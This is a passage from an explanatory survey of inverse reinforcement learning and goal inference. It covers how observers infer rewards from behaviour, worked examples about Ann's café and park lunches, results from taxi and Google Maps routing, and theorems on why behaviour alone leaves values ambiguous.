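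Jara-Ettinger describes robots that use the same methods to predict where pedestrians are going and keep out of their way. Others choose routes that let people quickly tell where the robots are heading. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, because the program has to work out what someone would plan to do under every possible combination of beliefs and desires.

Neural networks can skip the planning by learning from examples which movements go with which goals. In 2019, a leading network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned in that way would need about 175,000 labelled examples a day. The network was built for one narrow task, so its need for data is weak evidence about today's general models, which draw on knowledge from enormous amounts of text and images. Jara-Ettinger proposed combining the two approaches,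 with a network making a quick guess about someone's state of mind and a planning model checking and refining it.

An AI model that watches a film of the student can fail in two ways, and a single score doesn't distinguish them. It might miss that he turned round at the corner, or it might detect the turn but fail to infer that he was disappointed. Giving the same model a written account of the same film can help show which is happening. Suppose, with invented figures, that it correctly names the student's favourite truck in 60% of films and 90% of written accounts. Most of its errors on the films would then come from perception. If it scored 60% on both, better perception would not help much. The word-guessing experiments used the same method when they gave similar groups of students different evidence about the same verbs.

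A written account used to test a model has to describe only movements, such as "He walked round the building, stopped and walked back", because "he went to look for the Mexican truck" states the goal the model is supposed to infer.

An observer can also answer wrongly because the film doesn't show enough to determine the answer. When the student goes straight to the Korean truck, nothing he does shows whether he prefers Lebanese or Mexican food, so even a perfect observer would be right only half the time. An AI model that scores 50% on such questions has done as well as anyone could. So a fair test needs an estimate of the best possible score, or at least the scores of people who watched the same films.

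Test designers also have to decide which answers count as correct. They can use the average person's judgement, which rewards a model for sharing people's mistakes. Or they can program a character with a known goal and ask the model to identify that goal. The correct answer is then certain, but the character moves the way its programmer thinks people move. A model could get full marks and still misread a real person who is tired, forgetful or trying to give up smoking.

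## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

The planning models chose among a few listed goals. The problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is more open, because the reward function behind someone's behaviour could assign almost any numbers to situations and actions.

### The ordinary problem

IRL methods describe a person's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function.

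Suppose, with invented figures, that Ann's café stamps her card on one visit and gives her a free cake on the next. At noon she is in one of two situations, with a stamp or without one, and she has two actions, going to the café or going to the park. The transition probabilities give the chance that each action leads to each new situation. Going to the café without a stamp gets her one, going with a stamp uses it up, and going to the park changes nothing. (If the barista forgot to stamp the card one time in ten, a visit without a stamp would get her one 90% of the time.) Her reward is 1 for the café without cake, 3 for the café with cake and 1.5 for the park. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after for 81%.

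In the ordinary problem, we know all five parts and want the policy with the highest discounted total. The usual solution gives every action a long-run value:

value of an action = reward now + 0.9 × value of the situation it leads to

The value of a situation is the value of the best action available in it. The equations show that when Ann has no stamp, a café visit is worth 19.5 and a park visit 19.0. These values are large because they include all her future lunches. She should go to the café even on days when she would enjoy the park more, because the visit brings her closer to the cake. When she has a stamp, a café visit is worth 20.5 and a park visit 20.0.

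### Turning the problem round

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), we know everything about the decision problem except the reward, and we observe the person's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make a given policy the best one. They assigned a reward to each situation, such as being in the café or being in the park.

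Oh's robotics lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for a policy to be the best one in a few lines. The best action has the highest sum of the reward now and the discounted value of what comes next. The reward now depends on where Ann already is, so it is the same whatever she does and drops out of the comparison. For her policy to be the best one, the action we observe must therefore lead to situations with at least as high an expected value as any other action would.

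Suppose Ann always goes to the café. The condition rules out a reward of 0 for the café and 1 for the park, but allows 1 for the café and 0 for the park, or 100 and 0. It also allows 0 for both, because if nothing gives Ann any reward, the café is as good a choice as any. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any behaviour by any person.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. They preferred the one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero. But doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the rule only works with a limit on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives the café 1 and the park −1, although Ann's behaviour fits 1 and 0.5 equally well.

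The condition also assumes that people always choose the best action. If Ann always does, and goes to the café 73% of the time and the park 27%, the two must be equal in value, because otherwise she would never pick the worse one. We would have to conclude that she has no preference, although she goes to the café almost three times as often.

### Copying a driver without knowing what she wants

Most drivers could not write down how much a safe following distance matters compared with arriving early. Abbeel and Ng (2004) say in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they couldn't either. They suggest that the true reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is very hard to express as a function of speeds and lanes.

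They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the programmer can list, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown. Suppose that in an hour a driver spends 40 minutes in the middle lane and 2 minutes too close to another car, and has no collisions. Leaving discounting aside, her total reward is 40 times the weight on the middle lane plus 2 times the weight on driving too close. A machine that drives with the same totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

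To reach this match, their algorithm starts with an arbitrary driving policy and adds up its features. It then looks for the weights under which the human beats this policy by the widest margin, which is a guess at what she wants. Next it works out the best policy under those weights and adds it to its collection. It repeats the last two steps until no weights let the human beat the whole collection by more than a small amount.

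Abbeel and Ng proved that this process always ends, and that the resulting policy does almost as well as the human by her own standards. The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee depends on the number of features but doesn't grow with the number of situations, so the machine needn't have watched her in every possible pattern of traffic.

The algorithm may never find the demonstrator's true reward. A machine can still do as well as she does by her own standards, even if nobody knows what they are, provided the list of features is right. If she cares about something that isn't on the list, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much it matters to her.

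Different ways of driving can also produce the same totals. If the driver spends half of every trip in the middle lane, a machine could match her by tossing a coin before each trip and then either staying in the middle lane throughout or avoiding it completely. The algorithm can produce mixtures of this kind, so the machine may match her average without driving like her on any single trip.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

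Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to every possible reward function instead of looking for a single answer. They do this with softmax choice and Bayes' rule, as the observer did with the hypotheses about Ann. The probabilities show the observer how much remains uncertain.

Softmax also deals with the zero reward, because it implies that someone who gets no reward from anything chooses at random. If Ann goes to the café on 73 days out of 100, a preference of 1 unit for the café (with β at 1) makes that record about 59,000 times as probable as no preference does.

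The starting probabilities still influence the answer. According to Rawat and Rust, the same work found that the earlier margin rule gives the same answer as the Bayesian method would if the observer began by assuming that most rewards are zero or close to it. The margin rule therefore already contained an assumption about what people are like.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching features, but asked which of the many matching patterns of behaviour an observer should choose. They proposed the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the feature totals allow, so that the observer adds no preference the data don't require.

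The rule leads to a softmax formula for entire routes. Two routes with the same reward are equally probable, and a route with 1 unit more reward is about 2.7 times as probable. To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with initial guesses, calculates how often a driver with those weights would use each road, and compares the predicted totals with the real ones. If real drivers used more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways and repeats the calculation.

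The Bayesian method instead applies softmax at each junction, which can give different predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two roads leave A. One is the first route, and the other later forks into the remaining two. If drivers choose at each junction, half take the first route and a quarter take each of the others. The maximum-entropy model predicts that a third take each route. Ziebart and colleagues object that under the junction rule, the best route may not be the most probable.

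To test the models on real choices, the researchers used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each segment by features such as its speed limit, its number of lanes and the sharpness of the turn onto it. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

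| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin rule | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was reliably but only slightly better than the others. Predicting that drivers take the fastest route already achieves most of its accuracy. IRL improves on this by learning, for example, how many extra seconds a taxi driver will drive to avoid a hard left turn. Drivers' choices alone don't determine a unit, so the researchers could express these preferences in seconds only by fixing one of them in advance, counting interstate driving as 65 miles per hour.

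### What Ann's lunches reveal

With only two options, the softmax rule is easy to run backwards. Divide the probability of one option by the probability of the other, take the logarithm, and the result is β times the difference between them:

log(P(café) / P(park)) = β × (café − park)

Ann goes to the café 73% of the time and to the park 27% of the time. The ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. The café is therefore worth about 1/β more to her than the park, which is 1 unit if β is 1 and 5 units if β is 0.2.

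More data would improve our estimate of the logarithm, but not of β. After 100 lunches, 73 of them at the café, the logarithm could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. After 10,000 lunches in the same proportion, we would know it to within about 0.05. We still wouldn't know whether Ann enjoys either place, because changing both rewards by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. She might love both, or dislike both and go out only because the office is noisy.

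Rawat and Rust show that if today's choice affects tomorrow, the logarithm gives the difference in long-run value. Suppose the Ann who collects stamps follows softmax with β at 1. On days without a stamp, she goes to the café about 60% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the card would conclude that she likes the café about 0.4 units more than the park. In fact, she enjoys the park 0.5 units more on those days and goes to the café because of tomorrow's cake.

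Softmax rules out the zero reward, but another reward fits anyone's behaviour just as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an observer can always use the logarithm of each choice's observed probability as its reward. If Ann goes to the café 73% of the time, this gives −0.31 for the café and −1.31 for the park, which differ by 1 as they should. These rewards predict her choices perfectly even if she plans ahead, because they give every future situation a value of exactly zero. But they only restate her policy, so we learn nothing from them about why she goes to the café.

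### The same mathematics in economics

Economists had already derived these formulas in a different way, and the general idea is even older. In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked which goals would make a given control system optimal.

In 1987 John Rust extended an existing theory of one-off choices to decisions that affect the future. His example was a manager who decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. Keeping the old engine saves money now but makes a breakdown more likely. Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice models.

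Rust added a random amount to the reward of each action to represent what the manager knows and the economist doesn't, such as an odd noise from the engine. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the manager's choices look random to the economist, and their probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly.

Maximum-entropy IRL has no hidden information, but it adds a bonus to the reward for spreading choices evenly. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average value of the manager's hidden information. The two theories therefore predict the same choices and estimate the same reward from the same data. Economists and computer scientists have since borrowed methods from each other. The agreement makes the mathematics more trustworthy, but it isn't independent evidence that people choose this way, since both fields started by assuming that people maximise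 something.

Economists usually choose among the many rewards that fit the behaviour by fixing the reward of one option, often 0 for doing nothing. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction online, which the survey describes, set the reward for abandoning the story to 0. The researchers could then estimate what each further episode was worth to readers.

Both fields infer the reward to predict behaviour in new circumstances, where a copied policy is no use. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data are little help in predicting what Danes would do if the tax fell. Economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to infer their preferences, then simulated other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most people better off, raise more money and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

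In the survey's example from machine learning, researchers trained one copy of a simulated four-legged robot only to imitate good walking, and another with a form of IRL that separates the reward from the way the robot's body works. When they disabled two of the robot's legs, the imitator failed completely, while the copy with an inferred reward learned to crawl.

### 110 million trips

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. IRL is hard to use on this scale mainly because the algorithm has to find the best behaviour again each time it adjusts the reward. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, divided the world's roads into regions, simplified the map and trained a separate model for each region. The models had 360 million parameters in total and learned from 110 million trips.

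A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. Compared with the best hand-tuned rules, the new system's match rate was 15.9% higher in relative terms for drivers, and 24.1% higher for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For drivers worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43% of trips to about 50%.

The researchers also compared several versions in nine cities, from Manila to Syracuse, which shows where the improvement came from.

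| How the system scores a route | Exact matches, driving |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, simple weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL, separate number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL, neural network and separate numbers | 50.3% |

Giving every road segment its own reward value helped much more than the choice of IRL method. With the same kind of reward, the researchers' new algorithm beat the next-best one by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

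Not all of those separate numbers are preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers went through it, and the method could explain this only by changing the reward it inferred, so it gave the gated stretch a large bonus that cancelled the penalty. Ann's false belief about the park also caused an error in the inferred reward, but there Ann was mistaken, whereas here the observer was.

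Another limitation is that the trips were recorded while people were using the app to navigate, so many of them had probably taken a route that Google suggested. This is an inference, but if it's right, the model learned partly from routes its predecessor had recommended. Barnes and colleagues warn that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

Their algorithm assumes that a driver considers all the possible routes for the next few road segments and expects to take the best route from there. Looking ten segments ahead gave the most accurate predictions, slightly better than assuming that drivers consider every route to the destination. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way.

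### People who don't plan far ahead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing how far ahead people plan to change from moment to moment. For example, someone stepping into traffic may think only about the next car, while someone waiting on the pavement may plan the whole crossing.

The new method builds on adversarial IRL, a standard method that trains two programs against each other. One imitates a person, while the other is trained to distinguish the imitation from the person's actual behaviour and, in doing so, learns a reward for the imitator to pursue. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new version has several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, and a separate program sets each planner's weight in each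 situation.

The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road within 30 seconds and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They tested each method on road layouts and traffic absent from its training data, and measured how often its top choice matched what the person did.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
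| One fixed planning distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Distance varies between attempts | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Distance varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an attempt helped on both tasks. But a program that copied people's actions without inferring what they wanted predicted the next action better than all the IRL methods. On the highway, a simple rule based on how soon the car would hit the one in front also predicted better than they did. IRL was better at reproducing the outcomes of whole attempts. When the programs controlled the simulated pedestrian or car, the new method's success rates were the closest to people's, though its lead over plain imitation was small.

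The better planning model barely changed the inferred reward. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, nearly as high as the correlation between two training runs of the same method. In these tasks, the improvement came mostly from a better account of how people plan, though agreement between two inferred rewards doesn't show that either is right.

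Kim and colleagues also tested whether the inferred foresight was related to participants' anxiety and impulsivity. In the crossing task, people whose planning distance varied less tended to report more anxiety (correlation −0.30). When the researchers controlled for people's scores on the task, the correlation weakened to −0.23, which could be due to chance. More impulsive people changed their planning distance more when a vehicle was close, but this was clear only on the highway, where the measure of change also varied a lot between training runs. These results hint that the model captures something real about how far ahead people look, but they are too weak to confirm it.

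### What the observer has to supply

These methods all infer one missing part of a Markov decision process, so the observer has to supply the others, including the options available. An observer whose model of Ann contains only a café and a park will interpret every lunch as a choice between them, even on days when she wanted to stay at her desk and couldn't.

The methods also need Ann's beliefs about what each action will lead to. Most of them use the true transition probabilities and assume that she knows them. Some newer methods learn the transitions from the data, but they still assume that the person expects what usually happens. The observer usually chooses the discount factor too. If the observer assumes that Ann gives no weight to future rewards, her trips to the café for the cake look like a taste for plain coffee.

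The reward has to stay fixed while the observer collects data, and often it has to be the same for many people. The Pittsburgh study inferred one reward for all 25 taxi drivers, and Google's models inferred one for everybody driving in a region. If half the drivers in a city loved motorways and half hated them, a single reward would describe a driver who was nearly indifferent to them.

Finally, the methods need a rule for how people fall short of the best choice. Ng and Russell assumed that people always make the best choice. The softmax methods assume that people choose with some randomness, and that they choose an option less often the worse it is. Kim and colleagues replaced one part of this rule with a limit on how far ahead people plan, though they had to choose the possible planning distances themselves. None of these rules covers someone who makes the same mistake every day, so the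 methods would treat that mistake as something the person wants.

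## When does behaviour fail to settle what someone values?

Even an observer who watched Ann forever couldn't tell which of many reward functions guides her choices, how well she pursues what she wants, or what she believes. Researchers have proved theorems about all three ambiguities. Some do no harm unless Ann's circumstances change, but others could lead a machine to do the opposite of what she wants.

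### Different rewards, same lunches

Suppose Ann walks from her office to either the café or the park, eats, and leaves, at which point the example ends. Arriving at the café gives her a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A trip to the café is therefore worth 1 in total, and a trip to the park is worth 0.

Now give each place a number, called its potential: 10 for the café, −10 for the park, and 0 for the office and the end of lunch. Then change the reward for every step by this rule:

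new reward = old reward + 0.9 × potential of the place she goes to − potential of the place she leaves

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office to café | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| Café to end of lunch | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Office to park | 0 | 0 − 9 − 0 = −9 |
| Park to end of lunch | 0 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |

The café still totals 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1, and the park still totals −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The old reward describes someone who likes the café, while the new one describes someone who loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, and who feels the opposite about the park. Both rewards predict the same choices, whether Ann always takes the better option or follows softmax, because both rules depend only on the difference between the totals.

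The rule works because Ann gains a place's potential when she arrives and loses it when she leaves. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which behaviour is best. Since the potentials can be any numbers, infinitely many rewards fit Ann's lunches.

If people follow softmax and the observer knows the discount factor and what each action leads to, potential shaping is essentially the only way two rewards that predict the same choices can differ. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this in 2002, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates their result in machine learning terms.

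If we assume that Ann always takes the best option, and she goes to the café every day, then the café must be at least as good as the park or her desk, but we can't tell whether she prefers the park or her desk. If we assume she follows softmax, we can rank all three from how often she has lunch at each. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Under softmax, all the rewards that fit someone's behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. If the person always chooses the best action, those rewards agree on the best policies but, except in the simplest problems, can disagree about the rest. So Ann's occasional lunches elsewhere are useful evidence, provided the observer is right about why they happen.

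### When the wrong reward does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. If every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to our question, we don't need to know which one is true.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of each choice's probability as a stand-in for the reward. This stand-in only describes what Ann does, but it still correctly shows how much better one policy is for her than another.

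A good test is the Ann who collects stamps at the café and enjoys the park more except on cake days. Under softmax, she goes to the café 60% of the time when she has no stamp and 64% when she has one. If she starts without a stamp, always going to the café would be worth 19.47 to her and always going to the park 15.00, a gap of 4.47. The stand-in assigns these policies values of −4.76 and −9.24, which give the same gap before rounding. It also correctly predicts what she would do if somebody took away one of her options.

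These guarantees hold only while her actions keep leading to the same results. Suppose the café scraps its stamp card. The real Ann now has no cake to look forward to, and she enjoys the park more on ordinary days, so her café visits fall to 38%. The stand-in predicts that she will keep going 60% of the time.

Inference can go wrong in a more extreme way when the reward depends on how things turn out. Suppose the café sells a surprise lunch that is soup half the time and curry the other half, and Ann's choices show that it is worth 2 to her on average. Soup and curry might both be worth 2, but soup could also be worth 12 and curry −8, or soup −98 and curry 102. If the kitchen starts serving soup 60% of the time, the surprise lunch is worth 2, 4 or −18, respectively.

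Skalse and colleagues proved that, under this sort of ambiguity, the learned reward is unconstrained in any situation where the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Skalse and Abate add that a change in a single situation can make the learned reward as wrong as their measure allows, which they admit may be surprising.

These are worst cases. The theorems show that the data can't rule out an Ann whose dislike of soup is fifty times as strong as the usual liking for curry, but an observer who thinks such people are rare can reasonably ignore the possibility. That judgement relies on the observer's knowledge of people, and the observer would need another basis for judging less familiar choices.

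### What would pin the reward down?

The stamp card example has four rewards, one for each lunch place with and without a stamp. Ann's policy gives only two numbers, the 60% and the 64%, so the observer needs two more facts to work out all four.

Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming the reward of one option in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can give wrong predictions about new circumstances, even if the model fits the old behaviour perfectly. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can instead know only the average reward that some reference policy would earn in each situation. For example, we might know that someone choosing at random would earn an average of 0, or we might have measured how satisfied people were with randomly assigned lunches.

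Watching Ann in different conditions also helps. Rawat and Rust describe a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that an observer who sees someone act in two environments that work differently enough can determine that person's rewards up to a constant added to all of them. For example, when the stamp card ended, Ann's café visits dropped to 38%, from which the observer can infer that she likes the park 0.5 more than the café on ordinary days. Since she used to go to the café 60% of the time, the observer can then calculate how much a stamp was worth to her, and from that how much she enjoyed the cake.

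Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity when they have different gaps. They find that most kinds have similar gaps within a single environment, so they too recommend collecting data from several environments.

Another way to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour is to prefer those with a certain structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies people whose rewards change over time. Changing rewards make the ambiguity worse because it can arise at every step. Someone who goes from A to B may like B or dislike A. The paper's algorithm finds the reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. This is sensible if people's tastes are fairly stable, but rewards that change more often can fit the data just as well.

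### Does she want what she does?

All of this assumes that the observer knows how Ann turns her wishes into actions. IRL theory calls this process, including its mistakes and biases, a planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the observer doesn't know the planner either.

An observer may already know what Ann would do in every situation and how the environment works, and only have to split her policy into a planner and a reward. Even then, if Ann always goes to the café, at least three explanations fit.

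| Ann | Reward for the café | Reward for the park | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes to the café whatever the rewards are |

A machine designed to help would take the first Ann to the café and keep the second away from it, and for the third its choice wouldn't matter. Watching her in more places wouldn't settle which Ann she is, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Any reward fits her behaviour, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and does what she does.

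Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine then does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible machine could. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the machine always takes Ann to the café and her true reward is −1 there and 1 in the park, it loses 2, the most it can lose. Its safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average.

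### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, scientists' usual rule of preferring simpler explanations to far-fetched ones, doesn't rule out an anti-rational Ann, although she sounds needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

First, every explanation contains a full description of Ann's policy, since running the planner on the reward produces that policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.

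Second, the three explanations in the table are hardly longer than that, because each only adds a line to a program for Ann's policy, such as "do this whatever the reward is" or "reward doing this, then pick the best option". They are therefore among the simplest possible explanations.

Third, if we take any sensible account of Ann, reverse every reward and have the planner minimise instead of maximise, the new account predicts the same behaviour. This adds only a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she values from the exact reverse.

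The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove, is that a sensible account of Ann is more complex than the three in the table. One of their reasons is that a sensible account has to include the size of her biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of such effects in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person can change their mind when the questions come in a different order. So an account of Ann's mistakes also contains information about whoever wrote it, which isn't in her behaviour.

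The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right account of Ann is a single character and therefore the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still not separate Ann's values from their opposite. That part needs only the sign change.

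### What could rule out the wrong Ann?

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share assumptions about how others behave, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer what someone values. Programmers could write them down, or a machine might learn them from what people write.

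It seems easy to exclude the anti-rational Ann, since we only need to assume that people do what they want more often than the opposite. The models that inferred a walker's destination from the route assumed this and more. But this assumption doesn't help much with a smoker who says she wants to quit. She may really want to smoke and say otherwise to please her doctor, or she may want to quit and fail every day. Both are plausible, and people disagree about such cases.

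A machine could also learn people's biases from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. One way to do this is to watch people in tasks where we know what they want, such as games with a prize, and see how they fall short. The machine can then use the same planner to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This avoids the theorem by giving the machine extra information, namely the reward in the first set of tasks. It also assumes that people make the same sorts of mistake in both settings. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with the approach.

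The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* that the main difficulty of inferring someone's values would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. If we knew what a person would do in every situation, we could imitate them perfectly, but to do better than they do, we would have to know which of their actions were mistakes. Researchers usually treat mistakes as random noise, which is clearly wrong for people. A more accurate model of behaviour would not identify the mistakes, because it predicts them along with everything else.

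This seems too strong to me only if "doing better" means correcting every mistake. A machine could often help without settling the hard cases, for example by carrying out Ann's plans faster than she can.

### Wanting the park and believing it closed

Ann's beliefs raise a milder form of the same problem, since she may go to the café only because she thinks the park is closed. Economists proved in the 1990s that choices alone can't generally separate preferences from beliefs.

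An observer who knows nothing about the stamp-collecting Ann has to work out nine unknowns: four rewards, her discount factor, and four beliefs about how likely each action is to leave her with a stamp. Her policy still supplies only two numbers. Her 60% means that she prefers the park on an ordinary day if she knows about the stamp card, but the café if she has never noticed the card.

Even if we know someone's rewards, we can't always predict what they will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also affects the disease. We know what the system is trying to achieve, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works on its usual patients. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything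 the system has seen so far but differ on which treatment is better for these patients. We can't tell from its past choices which model it has learned.

Past behaviour narrows the possibilities. On a scale from −1 to 1, it may show only that the system considers the second treatment somewhere between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first. If the range excludes zero, an observer can be sure that the system will avoid a particular choice. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this.

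The argument concerns AI systems but should also apply to people, because it assumes only that the system chooses what its model of the world recommends. Ann may know that she feels more alert after lunch at the café without knowing whether the coffee or the walk is responsible. If the café moved next door to her office, she would keep going if she credited the coffee, but might not if she credited the walk. Her past lunches would look the same in either case, and in both cases she would have correctly predicted how she would feel.

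### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose is exactly right. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount a reward by the same proportion for each extra day they must wait, but psychologists have found that people give extra weight to rewards they can have almost immediately. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly right model of choice leads to a mostly right inferred reward.

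In a one-off choice, an observer using softmax infers that Ann prefers whatever she chooses most often. If she does prefer it, the observer gets the direction of her preference right even if her lapses don't follow softmax. The inference fails for a smoker who wants to quit, because her most frequent choice isn't the one she values. If she smokes on 90 days out of 100, the observer infers (with β at 1) that smoking is worth 2.2 units more to her than not smoking. If she kept smoking at that rate, another thousand days of observation would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

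Small errors in the observer's assumptions can matter more when choices affect the future. Suppose the observer has unlimited data on the stamp-collecting Ann and correctly assumes that she enjoys the park equally with or without a stamp, but is wrong about her discount factor, which is 0.9. The table shows how much more the observer thinks she enjoys the café than the park.

| Assumed discount factor | Café without cake | Café with cake |
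|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 (correct) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | −9.7 | 10.7 |

Every row fits Ann's behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't tell from it which row is right. Moving from 0.9 to 0.95 triples her apparent dislike of a plain café lunch. At 0.99, she seems to find the lunch dreadful and to put up with it only for the cake.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that unrealistic models could lead to large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models became more realistic. In another experimental study, Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person had could in some cases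 be catastrophic.

### People who are still learning

Someone trying out films may watch a few comedies before discovering they prefer thrillers. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat those choices as evidence of what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a person who starts out not knowing what is good for them.

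The first assumption is only that the person learns well enough for the average loss from their mistakes to shrink towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by guessing that it's whatever the person did last. The total loss from following these guesses is hardly more than the loss from the person's own mistakes.

But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some learner for whom the errors never shrink to zero. Someone who has settled on thrillers watches nothing else, so we never find out whether they consider comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

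An observer can learn more from someone who chooses by softmax over their current reward estimates, if those estimates approach the true rewards. Such a learner still occasionally tries options that seem worse, so the observer can recover the value of every option from how often they choose each one, given the softmax parameter β and the sum of all the rewards. Some related guarantees for these learners are still conjectures.

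Ann never goes back to check whether the park is closed, so she never learns, and neither description fits her. An observer who assumed that she was learning would conclude that the café was best for her. Seeing more of her lunches would only make the observer more confident in this mistake, much as more scenes seemed to make the students more confident in the wrong verb.

### Learning from people who aren't very good

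Observers often have data from many people, none of whom does the task perfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose a way to use such data without modelling anyone's mistakes. Their method requires a stated limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best. The rewards consistent with all these limits form the feasible reward set, and the method keeps every one of them.

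Suppose a colleague of Ann's always eats at the café, and we know that the café is at most 0.1 worse than the best choice. Then we can discard every reward that puts the park more than 0.1 above the café. Data from more people can only remove rewards from the set.

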